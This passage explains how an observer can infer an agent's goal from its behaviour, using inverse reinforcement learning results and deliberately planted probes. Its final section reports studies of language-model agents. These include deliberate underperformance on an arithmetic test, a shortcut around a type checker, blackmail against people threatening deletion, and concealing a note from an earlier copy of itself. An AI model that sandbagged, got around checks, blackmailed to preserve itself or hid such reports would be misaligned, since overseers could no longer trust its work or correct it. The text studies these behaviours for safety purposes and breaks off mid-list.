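An observer can predict an agent's optimal actions in the same environment despite a lot of ambiguity about its goal, but predicting what the agent will do after a software update requires data that rule out more of the possible goals.

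### Every reward that explains a policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for the entire set of rewards that fit a policy. They consider *entropy-regularised* agents, which maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied. The number λ sets the size of this bonus. Such an agent resembles a Boltzmann agent with β = 1/λ, except that it also takes account of its own future randomness when it plans. Its policy satisfies:

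λ log π(a | s) = f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

Here, f(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state *s′*. The sum runs over all possible next states. V(s) is the highest total the agent can expect from *s*, including the bonus.

Suppose the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ. The reward and V are still unknown, and rearranging the formula gives one in terms of the other:

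f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of numbers v(s), one for each state s, gives one reward function under which an agent has exactly the observed policy. They also prove that no other reward functions produce that policy.

With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward consists of *nk* numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives the observer only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, and *n* numbers remain free. With 10 states and 5 actions, the observer has 40 independent numbers from which to work out the reward's 50.

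The values of v are free because behavior in one environment, with one discount factor, doesn't reveal whether an agent likes an action or likes where it leads. If v is zero everywhere, the formula describes an agent that ignores the future and simply likes its frequent actions more. Other choices of v describe agents that plan far ahead and accept unpleasant steps for later gains. All these agents act alike under those conditions. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume the short-sighted agent.

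One test of this used a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. A program searched for a reward that would reproduce the agent's policy at γ = 0.95, starting from six random guesses. The recovered rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. The program had the exact policy and transition probabilities, so more data could not have helped.

### A second discount factor or a second environment

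In the same experiment, the program received a second policy, for an agent with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.25. It now recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

The courier example shows why a different discount factor helps tell goals apart. At γ = 0.9, a courier paid on delivery and one paid on collection make the same choices. At γ = 0.25, the one paid on delivery stops going to the warehouse because the money comes too late, while the other still goes.

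More generally, each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward. If both agents have the same reward, the two formulas must agree for every state and action. With 10 states and 5 actions, this gives 50 equations for 20 unknowns, the value of each state for each agent. Cao and colleagues call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour here.

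Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into one that a computer can check easily. Write T¹ₐ for the table of probabilities that action *a* leads from each state to each other state in environment 1, and T²ₐ for the same table in environment 2. I is the identity matrix. Place the following block for each action on top of the next:

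[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has *rank* (number of independent rows) 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was always 35, as the condition requires. The condition also held in a grid of 100 squares when they changed only how often a move had an unintended result, or only the discount factor.

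Real environments are less varied than random ones. The courier example fails the test if only the discount factor changes. The courier never returns to the depot, so a bonus for leaving it by either road doesn't affect which road the courier chooses, whatever the discount factor.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of agents is enough to separate all goals if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agents do. An agent that cannot affect the wind behaves the same whether or not it enjoys windy days. For the database agent, the company's share price might be such a variable. Any interest the agent had in the share price would not show during migrations, but it could matter if the company later let the agent trade.

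These results hold only if the reward depends on just the state and the action. If it can also depend on the next state, as the courier's does, potential-based shaping remains undetectable in every environment with the same discount factor, but the resulting ambiguity is harmless in those environments.

The observer must also know how far ahead each agent plans (its discount factor), which nobody is likely to know for a software agent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong assumptions about the discount factors can leave either no reward that fits the observed policies or exactly one (up to a constant), which may be false. In the paper's experiments with more than two agents, though, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so the observer could often infer both the reward and the discount factors.

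A deadline can sometimes take the place of a second environment. On the last step of a run, the agent has no later steps to plan for, so its choices depend only on the immediate reward and any reward for where it ends up. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who knows this final reward can recover the rest of the reward up to a constant, if the reward does not change during the run and the agent can reach enough different states by enough different routes. But the observer needs the agent's action probabilities at every step up to the deadline, and estimating these means watching many complete runs.

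### Ambiguity that an observer can ignore

Recovering the full reward is often unnecessary. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition, which checks whether every reward that fits the agents seen so far leads to the best policy in a particular new environment. They tested it in a grid with wind from four directions. Although the reward was impossible to identify, any reward that fitted agents observed under four different wind patterns was good enough to train an optimal agent under a new pattern, and observing a fifth agent added nothing.

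A similar result appeared in an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates randomly. The rank was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the firm's reward. Observing the firm in two economies was still enough to predict its investments in a third with much larger fluctuations.

How much an observation helps also depends on the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that contain the same kinds of squares in different arrangements. It shows that the rewards consistent with unlimited feedback in one grid are a strict subset of those consistent with unlimited feedback in the other. A reward learned in the more informative grid works in both, but a reward learned only in the other may fail when the agent moves to the more informative one.

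Harmful ambiguity can be corrected when it appears. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that performs a series of tasks for a person and receives a demonstration whenever it acts worse than the person would have. They aim to limit the number of such surprises, so a difference between the agent's goal and the person's needs no correction if it never causes one. This approach is less suitable when a single surprise could mean losing the only copy of a database.

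Another way is to assume more about the reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (its sales, its existing capital and its investment), they could recover the weights exactly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the reward is sparse, with few non-zero values, or has low rank. Such assumptions can make a goal identifiable in theory, but if the agent cares about something they exclude, the observer may infer a precise but incorrect goal.

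### A better completion check hides the rival goal

In the database example, the company can make the goals harder to distinguish by improving its completion check. With the original check, which only counts rows, comparing the databases is worth about 3.6 units to an agent with the intended goal and takes about 1.4 units of effort, giving the net gain of 2.2 used to calculate the earlier probabilities. An agent with the rival goal would spend the same effort and gain nothing from the comparison.

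Suppose the company adds tests of the contents, and both agents know how good the tests are. If faults are rare, the benefit of the comparison is roughly proportional to the share of faults that the check still misses. The next table still uses β = 1 and error rates of 1% for Wald's test.

| Faults in the contents that the check misses | Probability of skipping under intended goal | Probability of skipping under rival goal | Likelihood ratio of a skip | Migrations needed if rival |
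|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 | about 3.3 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2 | about 13 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.09 | about 410 |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | no number is enough |

When the check catches every fault, the comparison is wasted effort for an agent with either goal. If agents are also equally likely to run the check whichever goal they have, the probability of the rival goal is still 1% after observing a thousand migrations.

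The better check prevents bad copies but leaves a dangerous ambiguity. If an update later broke the tests of the contents and the agents noticed, an agent with the intended goal would resume the comparison 90% of the time, and an agent with the rival goal only 20% of the time.

### What part of a run leaves out

The theorems above assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy. Cao and colleagues describe how to estimate it from a long trajectory. For each state, the observer counts how often the agent took each action and divides by the number of visits. This works if the agent keeps returning to every state and sometimes takes every action there. If the agent skips the comparison 10% of the time, the company would need to see it face that choice about 900 times to estimate the probability with a standard error of one percentage point.

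A partial trajectory of a single migration is much less informative. The agent visits each state once, so the estimated probability of every action is either 1 or 0. The formula for the reward takes the logarithm of this probability, and the logarithm of zero is negative infinity, so every action the agent did not take would appear infinitely bad. The observer therefore has to make assumptions about how the agent plans and makes mistakes, as inverse planning does.

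Some branches also go unexplored by chance. If the completion check returns "pass", the observer never sees what the agent would have done after "fail". An agent with the intended goal might repair the copy, while an agent with the rival goal might try to alter the check. Their logs could be identical in every migration that goes well.

The states an agent avoids can still provide some evidence about its goals. Skalse and colleagues note that if an optimal agent never enters a state, the reward there can vary widely, but it can't be high enough to make entering that state better than what the agent did. If the database agent could easily have edited the completion check and did not, editing it was probably not worth much to the agent at that point. This inference is weaker if the agent makes mistakes or did not know that it could edit the check.

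An observer who has seen only the first half of a run also does not know how the agent's choices would change as the deadline approached, and those changes would be evidence about its goals.

Collecting more runs improves the estimate of only part of the reward. Skalse and colleagues left open how much an observer can learn from a limited amount of data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one answer, a bound on the squared estimation error whose main term is proportional to 1/n for *n* samples, so doubling the data halves that term. When the data cannot identify the whole reward, the bound covers only the part they can identify. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no other method of analysis can recover the rest.

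The transition probabilities are usually estimates too, and small errors can make two environments look more different than they are. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a safety margin before the observer can rely on the result. With five actions and a larger discount factor of 0.95, their measure of how clearly the equations differ must exceed about three times the error in the estimated probabilities.

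An observer who can't identify the goal may still be able to rule out some of what the agent might do next. Bellot and colleagues calculate bounds that cover every behaviour consistent with the data. They don't assign probabilities to the possibilities, so the bounds include even very unlikely behaviours. For the database company, the bounds would have to allow for an agent that skips the comparison as soon as the check stops working, even if only one agent in a hundred has the rival goal.

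## Choosing a change to the environment that separates the goals

If the best actions for two goals are the same now, an observer can look for a change to the agent's environment or instructions that would make them differ, rather than wait for the environment to change by itself. Deliberately making such a change is called a *probe*. Langosco and colleagues used one when they moved the coin in CoinRun.

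A probe has four steps:

1. Find a change after which the candidate goals recommend different actions.
2. Estimate how likely each possible response is under each goal.
3. Make the change and record what the agent does.
4. Update the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule, as for any other action.

The observer should estimate the probabilities before seeing the response. Otherwise, they may choose figures that suit the goal they already suspect.

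### An error that the check will miss

In the database example, the agent has run the check and skipped the comparison, so the rival goal's probability is 7.9%. The company holds back permission for the deletion and garbles the customer names in one table of the new copy. It then asks the agent for a short description of that table, so the agent will see the names whatever its goal is. The number of rows has not changed, and the completion check would still return "pass".

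An agent has a reason to repair the names if it wants a correct copy, but not if it only wants to pass. Suppose an agent with the intended goal leaves the error unrepaired with probability 0.1, and an agent with the rival goal does so with probability 0.9. After one probe, an unrepaired error has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the rival goal's probability to 43%, while a repaired error has a ratio of 1/9 and lowers it to 0.9%. The next table shows what happens if the company plants a second error and the two responses are independent.

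| Response to two planted errors | Combined likelihood ratio | Rival's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both left unrepaired | 81 | 87% |
| One left, one repaired | 1 | 7.9% |
| Both repaired | 1/81 | 0.1% |

The mixed result occurs 18% of the time under either goal, and it leaves the company where it started.

### Which probe to choose

A company usually has several possible probes and time for only a few. A common rule is to choose the one with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the average amount by which the result will reduce the observer's uncertainty. For two goals, *entropy* measures the uncertainty in bits:

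H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when the observer is certain and 1 when the goals are equally likely. If p is the rival's probability now and p′ is its probability after the probe, then:

expected information gain = H(p) − E[H(p′)]

E is the average over the possible responses, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is. At 7.9%, the company's uncertainty is 0.40 bits. The table compares three probes, again with invented probabilities.

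| Probe and response | Probability if rival | Probability if intended | Rival's probability after this response | Rival's probability otherwise | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garble some names; agent leaves them | 0.9 | 0.1 | 43% | 0.9% | 0.17 |
| Put the check's source code in the agent's folder; agent opens it | 0.5 | 0.01 | 81% | 4.1% | 0.13 |
| Delete some rows; agent leaves them missing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 0 |

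Deleting rows is useless because the check would notice, so agents with either goal would replace them. Opening the source code would be the most incriminating response in the table, but it is also rare. The garbled names have a higher expected gain because both responses are informative. (If the agent leaves the names garbled, the company's uncertainty actually rises, from 0.40 bits to 0.99. The probe is still worthwhile on average, because a repair is much more likely and removes most of the doubt.)

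Information gain does not account for what the company will do with the answer. With the earlier figures for the cost of a pause and the avoidable loss, the company should pause the agent if the rival goal's probability is above 2%. The source code probe leaves the probability above 2% whatever the agent does, so it cannot change that decision. Garbling the names can change it, because if the agent repairs them, the company can let it continue, with an expected loss of about $9,400. If the agent does not repair them, the company pays $20,000 for the pause. The average is about $11,100, compared with $20,000 for pausing without a probe, so this probe is worth up to about $8,900.

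### When a second probe adds little

The 87% figure relies on the assumption that the second response is independent of the first once the goal is known. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) makes the same assumption when it combines a person's demonstrations in several environments by multiplying their probabilities. The assumption is reasonable if the reward function and the environment together account for everything the demonstrations have in common, but two responses from one software agent may share other causes.

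For example, the agent may leave the first error alone because it believes that another team will clean up the names later, and it will then leave the second alone for the same reason. Suppose that an agent that has left one error leaves the next with probability 0.5 if it has the intended goal and 0.95 if it has the rival goal. The second unrepaired error then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 and raises the rival goal's probability from 43% to 59%. If the second response always repeats the first, as with the reused migration script, the probability stays at 43%.

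The first probe can also change how the agent responds to the second. If the agent works out that somebody is planting errors, it may repair the next one whatever its goal. After an unrepaired error followed by a repaired one, the rival's probability would then stay at 43% instead of falling to 7.9%, as it would if the responses were independent.

An agent's responses to two different kinds of probe usually share fewer causes than its responses to two probes of the same kind. For example, an agent that expects another team to clean up the names has no special reason to open the check's source code. The two responses may still be related, and the company may have little data on how closely.

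### Recovering a whole reward function

One well-chosen change to the environment may be enough to separate two goals. Amin and Singh ask how many experiments it would take to recover an unknown reward function that assigns a value to every state. In each experiment, the observer chooses an environment and sees the agent's optimal action in every state. They first suppose that the observer can make any action lead to any state with any probability.

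In this method, the observer first finds the states that the agent values most and least. To find the most valued state, the observer pairs up the candidates and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each choice eliminates one candidate, and all the pairs fit into one experiment, so every experiment halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the least valued state in the same way.

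The observer then offers the agent a gamble in each of the other states. The agent can stay in its current state or take the gamble, which leads to either the best state or the worst. Suppose the best state is worth 1, the worst 0, and the current one 0.7. The agent will refuse a 50% chance of the best state and accept a 75% chance, so the observer learns that the current state is worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further gamble halves this range, and the observer can offer a different gamble in every state at once.

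The number of experiments grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With 1,024 states, ten experiments find the best state, ten find the worst, and seven more place every other state within 1% of its true value on this scale. Doubling the number of states adds two experiments. The result is as complete as theory allows because the units of reward are arbitrary and an agent that values every state equally could have made the same choices.

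No company can offer a software agent such clean choices, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who must pick from a fixed set of environments. Each result rules out some of the reward functions that fitted the earlier results. Their *greedy* method considers the least helpful result each environment could produce, and picks the environment where that result would rule out the most reward functions.

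The greedy method plans only one experiment ahead, but it does nearly as well as the best possible strategy if it can run more experiments. This is because experiments have diminishing returns, meaning that an environment rules out no more reward functions late in the series than it would have at the start. If the best strategy can guarantee a certain reduction with *n* environments, the greedy method comes within 1% of that reduction with about 4.6*n*, since the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. A "near-optimal" method may therefore need 46 experiments to come that close to what the best strategy achieves with ten.

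Amin and Singh tested the method on simulated agents in a grid of 100 squares, where the observer could choose the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The table gives the largest error in the estimated reward of any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

| How the observer chose the mazes | Largest error |
|---|---|
| The best result from any single maze | above 5 |
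| 25 mazes, chosen at random | 0.97 |
| 16 mazes, chosen greedily | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes, chosen greedily | 0.27 |

The random mazes seemed to stop helping after a while, probably because mazes of the same kind kept providing the same information. To save computing time, the greedy method considered only ten randomly drawn mazes in each round, so a wider search might do better still. These figures are for an observer who sees the agent's whole policy in each maze, not just one trajectory.

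Ruling out as many reward functions as possible treats every difference between them as equally important. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this wastes experiments on rewards in states that no good policy would ever visit. They choose the environment *T* that solves:

max over T, min over π, of E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)]

V*(R, T) is the highest value that any policy can achieve in that environment if the true reward function is R, and V(π, R, T) is the value that policy π achieves. The difference between them is the policy's loss, which is averaged over the reward functions that the observer still considers possible. For each environment, the observer finds the policy with the smallest average loss, then picks the environment where this smallest loss is largest. If it is zero in every available environment, the observer can stop, because optimising the average of the remaining reward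 functions already leads to optimal behaviour in every available environment.

In one example, a person walks through a maze to the nearest of three goal squares and avoids lava. Watching the person repeat the same maze would reveal only the nearest goal. After watching one walk in each of three mazes chosen by this rule, the program had found all three goals and most of the lava.

### Looking harder or changing the environment

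Sometimes two goals already produce different actions, but the observer cannot see them. The company could then read the database's query log to check whether the agent had opened the customer records. In other cases the actions are the same, so a better view of them will not help. Researchers have studied both problems under confusingly similar names.

In *active goal recognition*, the observer acts to gather information. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) studies an observer that also has its own work to do. In one test, a person walks along a corridor to one of 21 doors, which only the observer can open. At each step, the observer can work and earn 10 points, give up 2 points to see where the person is, or open a door. Opening the right door when the person has reached it earns 100 points, and a mistake loses 100.

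The best strategy a planning program found averaged 205 points. Under it, the observer worked for the first few steps, when looking would reveal little about which door the person was heading for, and then looked occasionally. An observer that only worked scored 157, one that could not work scored 68, and one that could always see the person without penalty scored 223. The program could not handle problems with more than about 6,000 states, far fewer than a software agent's environment typically has.

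*Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) uses landmarks, which are facts that must become true on the way to a goal, to choose what to observe. The observer picks a landmark that as few goals as possible share, then plans how to check it. For example, if a fugitive must pass the library to reach the airport but not to reach the railway or bus station, the police should send their drone to the library.

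The experiments measured how much of the run remained when the observer settled on the right goal. In simulated computer intrusions, the average was 79% for an active observer and 66% for a passive one. The active observer did better in all seven domains, by 5 to 22 percentage points. However, the agents always took optimal routes, and the experiments did not count the time the observer would need to carry out its tests.

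Shvo and McIlraith also found that an observer can accidentally sabotage the agent. When they allowed actions such as changing locks or shutting down servers, the planning program used them to make goals impossible, because that reliably ruled them out. But shutting down a server does not reveal whether anyone meant to attack it. They prevented the sabotage by removing every observer action that could affect a landmark. A company that searches automatically for good probes needs a similar restriction, or the search may favour changes that force the agent's choice.

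In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025), the observer can learn from a monitor that detects nothing. Suppose it can place one monitor on a map with two possible destinations. A monitor where both routes coincide will probably detect the traveller but won't show which destination they are heading for. A monitor on only one of the routes is informative even if it detects nothing, because the other destination then becomes more likely.

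Their observer keeps a probability for each combination of goal and position. It prefers actions that are likely to increase the sum of the squared probabilities of the goals, which serves the same purpose as reducing entropy. Two equally likely goals give a sum of 0.5, and goals with probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.82. The observer chooses an action by simulating many possible continuations with *Monte Carlo tree search*.

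Zhang and colleagues tested this on a grid with three candidate goals and an observer that could see only a few squares ahead. The table shows how often each observer gave the true goal a probability above one half by the end of the run. Each figure is based on 50 runs.

| Observer | Small grid, starts near the agent | Small grid, starts far away | Large grid, starts near | Large grid, starts far away |
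|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for the agent, then follows it | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Moves towards the agent's likeliest position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Tree search | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The simple rule of moving towards the agent's most likely position worked about as well as tree search at short range and twice as well at long range on the large grid. There, tree search looked only about four steps ahead on average, which was often too few to find the agent. The advantage of tree search is that it doesn't need a rule designed for the specific environment. The first two observers in the table also ignored the evidence from not seeing the agent, which partly explains their poor results.

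In *active goal recognition design*, the observer sees everything and changes the environment while the agent is acting, rather than redesigning it before the run. In *Active Goal Recognition Design*, Gall, Ruml and Keren give the example of a toddler running towards both a sandpit and a dangerous slide. Her caregiver can step into the middle of the path, so that the toddler has to go left or right and reveal where she is heading.

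The algorithm builds a tree of possible futures in which the observer and the agent take turns. On the agent's turns, it averages over the agent's possible moves, assuming that every optimal plan for a given goal is equally likely. On the observer's turns, it picks the change with the best average result. After each real move by the agent, the observer updates the goal probabilities and runs the search again.

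Gall and colleagues suggest judging the result by the fraction of the route that the agent has completed when its goal becomes clear. In one of their examples, blocking one passage reveals a goal three steps away one step sooner on average, and blocking another does the same for a goal four steps away. The two changes are equally good when measured in steps. By the fraction completed, blocking the first passage is more urgent, because it lowers the fraction from two thirds to one third, while blocking the second lowers it only from a half to a quarter.

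The observer also has to reach the square it wants to block before the agent passes it. The search accounts for this by simulating both sides' moves, but it takes exponentially longer as the routes get longer. The experiments measured this running time, so they do not show how much sooner an observer would recognise goals in practice.

Neither approach, as defined, would permit the company's planted error. Shvo and McIlraith's observer must leave all the agent's plans intact, and Gall and colleagues' observer must not make any goal harder to reach. Garbled names make more work for an agent whose goal is a correct copy. A probe that obeyed the second rule could remove only some of the equally good ways to reach each goal, and the company may not find such a probe that separates its two goals.

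### Probing the live run or a copy

The company can plant the error in the actual migration, or it can save the agent's state and start a copy from there. The saved state would have to include everything the agent has read and written, its files, its permissions and both databases.

A live probe can damage the work it is meant to protect. If the agent leaves the names garbled and the staff forget to restore them, the company will have corrupted its own records. The company needs a list of every planted error and must keep the old database until it has removed them all. If it runs the probe in a copy that cannot reach anything outside its own test system, the worst that should happen is the loss of a disposable database. The company must pause the live agent during the test, or the agent may delete the old database before the result is known.

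Planting the error in the live run shows how the agent responds in the real situation, but it also changes the rest of that run. An agent that finds garbled names may decide to compare every table, and the company will not learn whether the agent would have done so without the error. With copies, the company can plant the error in some and leave others unaltered. If agents in the unaltered copies also rewrite the customer table, perhaps because they reformat every table before finishing, then a rewrite in the altered copies is not a response to the error.

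A copy can be unrealistic, however. If the migration depends on an outside payment service or another team's replies, the company has to imitate them, and a poor imitation may change how the agent acts. Even an exact copy may choose differently from the live agent if its choices are partly random. Running several copies shows how often an agent in that state would leave the error.

Ten copies are not ten independent tests of the goal, because they all share the live agent's beliefs. Suppose one in twenty agents with the intended goal wrongly believes that somebody else will repair the names, and so always leaves them unrepaired. If the live agent is one of these, every copy will leave the error too. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 20, however many copies leave the error, and the rival goal's probability cannot rise above 63%.

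The agent may also notice the probe. In a live run, the clue could be an error that no copying program would make, or a file that changed after the agent last saved it. A copy may contain further clues, such as a customer database that no customer is using. Amato and Baisero, Gall and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues model agents that do not react strategically to an observer, so their results are little evidence of how an agent that suspects a test would behave.

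Suppose that when an agent with the rival goal notices the probe, it repairs the names as often as an agent with the intended goal would. The next table shows how this affects a single planted error.

| Chance that an agent with the rival goal notices | Rival's probability if the error is left | Rival's probability if it is repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 30% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 13% | 7.2% |
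| 100% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

If the chance of noticing is above about 14%, a repair no longer brings the rival's probability below the 2% threshold, so the company should pause the agent even if it repairs the error. An unrepaired error is still fairly strong evidence for the rival at a 50% chance of noticing. The company may therefore prefer to place a realistic, easily reversed error in the live database if an agent could readily recognise the copy. It may prefer the copy if even a brief error in the live database could harm a customer.

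## Changing the task to test the motives of language-model agents

The database company had to guess how agents with each goal would respond to a planted error. Researchers studying a language model can measure how it responds, because they can run a task hundreds of times, change one detail and repeat the runs. If a model cheats in 60% of runs under the original instructions and 5% under clearer ones, the difference is evidence about why it cheated.

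*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this kind of investigation *model forensics*. It describes a hypothetical company that catches a model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to speed up the program, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should prevent a repeat. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter.

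The post calls a harmful action a *mistake* if the model did not realise it was causing harm, and *misalignment* if the model knowingly went against the user's wishes. By this definition, a database agent that aims only to pass the completion check is making a mistake if it believes the company wants nothing more.

### Forming a hypothesis and testing it

The research paper *Model Incrimination* uses a two-step method to investigate why models acted as they did in six environments. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about its motives. They then work out what each hypothesis predicts would happen if the task were different, edit the prompt or the environment, and rerun the task to see which prediction holds. The chain of thought does not always accurately reflect a model's reasons, so it serves mainly as a source of hypotheses to test.

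Without it, investigators may not think of the right explanation. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing fake defamatory claims about the company, and made up other results in their place. This looked like deception, but closer inspection showed that the model had taken the claims for a *prompt injection*, an attempt to manipulate it through the text it reads, which it had been trained to ignore.

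Like the copies of a live run described earlier, a rerun needs at least the agent's full message history, its files, and a stand-in for any live service it used. A language model can simulate such services. *SchemeArena* (2026), which varies one feature of a scenario at a time, uses GPT-4o to generate the result of every tool call from the tool's description and the agent's input. It uses the same simulator for every model tested, which makes the runs easier to compare.

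### Deliberate failure on an arithmetic test

Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh investigated a case of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They adapted the task from work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Before answering some easy arithmetic questions, the model reads a documentation file about the answer format. The file also mentions that any model scoring above 50% will not be deployed and will have its knowledge of arithmetic removed.

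DeepSeek R1 can score nearly 100% on these questions, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. (Kroiz and Singh report both 59.3% and 60.5%.) R1 might have done this because it wanted to be deployed or to keep its abilities, but its chain of thought suggested another explanation. R1 often quoted a sentence in the prompt about finding out whether it could be deployed, combined this with the 50% rule, and concluded that the user wanted a low score.

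Kroiz and Singh tested this with two sets of edits. Both removed the sentence about deployment and lengthened the documentation to make the rule stand out less. One also added a comment saying the rule was for developers and models should ignore it. This reduced R1's sandbagging to 6.5%. The other moved the rule to a list of past changes, with a note saying the developers had removed it from the instructions so that models would not see it, but that it still applied. This reduced sandbagging to 4.2%. In OpenAI's o3, the combined changes reduced it from 31.6% to 0%.

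Neither set of edits added an instruction to do well or cancelled the penalty for a high score, so a model that strongly wanted to be deployed would still have had a reason to fail. For R1, the results are good evidence that confusion about the user's wishes caused most of the sandbagging, though perhaps not all of it. When the researchers reversed the rule so that low scores carried the penalty, R1 scored 50% or less in only 5 of 432 runs, or about 1%.

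### A dispute about o3

A researcher who worked on an earlier study of o3 objected that confusion could not explain the model's behaviour. In that study, o3 sandbagged when a high score would prevent its deployment or remove its knowledge, but not when a high score led to unrelated consequences used for comparison. A model that had mistaken the documentation for an instruction to fail should have sandbagged in both cases.

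One of the researchers behind the R1 experiments replied that confusion could also produce this pattern. Because the prompt said the testers wanted to know whether the model could be deployed, the model might have misread a rule about deployment, but no other rule, as a request for a low score. The objector then ran prompts without that statement 200 times each. In many of these versions, o3 still sandbagged by a statistically significant amount when its deployment or knowledge was at stake, but it did not do so in any version with the comparison consequences. The researcher accepted that these results answered his point.

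They still disagreed about what the edits had shown. The objector thought that some edit could make almost any bad behaviour disappear, even in a model trained to sandbag, so the disappearance of sandbagging was not evidence of confusion. The researcher replied that he had designed the edits to remove R1's confusion and then applied them unchanged to o3, without searching for edits that worked on o3. But he regretted writing that confusion fully explained the sandbagging in both models, and said he was less confident about o3 because he could not read its full chain of thought.

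The two sets of results are compatible if o3 has a weak preference for being deployed. Such a preference might affect its choice when the user's wishes are unclear but not when they are clear. Clarifying the instructions tests whether a motive is strong enough to override the user, so it can miss a weaker motive that varying the consequences could reveal. The objector claimed only that the preference had some effect, and the later results support that.

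### A shortcut past the type checker

In another case, the investigators tried to find out why a model took a shortcut and whether it knew the user would object. They asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model, to set up a program that checks a code library for type errors (such as using text where a number belongs) whenever someone saves a change to the project's history. The model also had to save a small change of its own. The library already contained many type errors, so the new checker blocked that change.

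The model could either fix all the errors or break its instructions by getting around the checker. It got around the checker in 13% of runs. Its chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

If the model was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The investigators varied the number of errors, and the rate of shortcuts fell smoothly with it. They also considered whether the model wrongly believed it was not supposed to fix the errors. If so, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. *Model Incrimination* concludes that the model has a real disposition towards actions that take less effort.

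To test whether Kimi knew that the user would object to the shortcut, the investigators let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A narrow review would miss the shortcut. If Kimi were trying to hide the shortcut, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors, but it did not.

The absence of concealment is only weak evidence that the model thought it was doing nothing wrong. The model may have recognised the choice as a test, failed to see that a narrow review would help it, or been unwilling to hide something it knew the user would dislike. If only one in five models that knew the user would object chose the narrow review to hide what they were doing, the absence of concealment would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which hardly changes the probabilities.

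Concealment tests would be more informative if investigators knew how often the tests catch a model that has something to hide. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests practising on pairs of models that take the same bad action, one on purpose and one by mistake. In one attempt, a model had to repay a friend, and an extra instruction told it to send money to an email address that differed from the friend's by one letter. The investigators let the other model repay the friend normally and then changed that letter throughout its record. A good investigation should find evidence against only the first model.

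### Edits that change more than intended

An edit to a prompt can affect a model in ways the investigators did not intend. For example, longer documentation might make a model less likely to mistake a rule for an instruction, but it might also make the model less likely to notice the rule. An edit can also remove only part of what it should. When Kroiz and Singh applied parts of their edits separately, R1's sandbagging fell by less than when they applied the edits in full.

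The original environment may make the behaviour under study more likely. Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people who threatened to delete them, which looks like self-preservation. The prompt included an instruction to analyse the situation and what it implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. Most of the blackmail therefore depended on an instruction that did not mention blackmail. The instruction does not explain the remaining 18%, and a company could easily give a real agent a similar one.

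Singh and Kroiz found a similar effect in a test of honesty. A model took a maths test and had to report anything suspicious. It found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, saying that the copy had secretly made the questions easier so that the results couldn't be used to choose a model for weapons work. R1 failed to report this in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a human developer. The chain of thought suggested that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier self.

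But the note ended with the hope that the reader would understand. Removing that sentence, or replacing it with an invitation for R1 to make up its own mind, greatly reduced the concealment. If R1 has a motive to be consistent, that motive therefore depends partly on someone appealing to it.

After building more than 20 environments, Kroiz and Singh recommend five properties:

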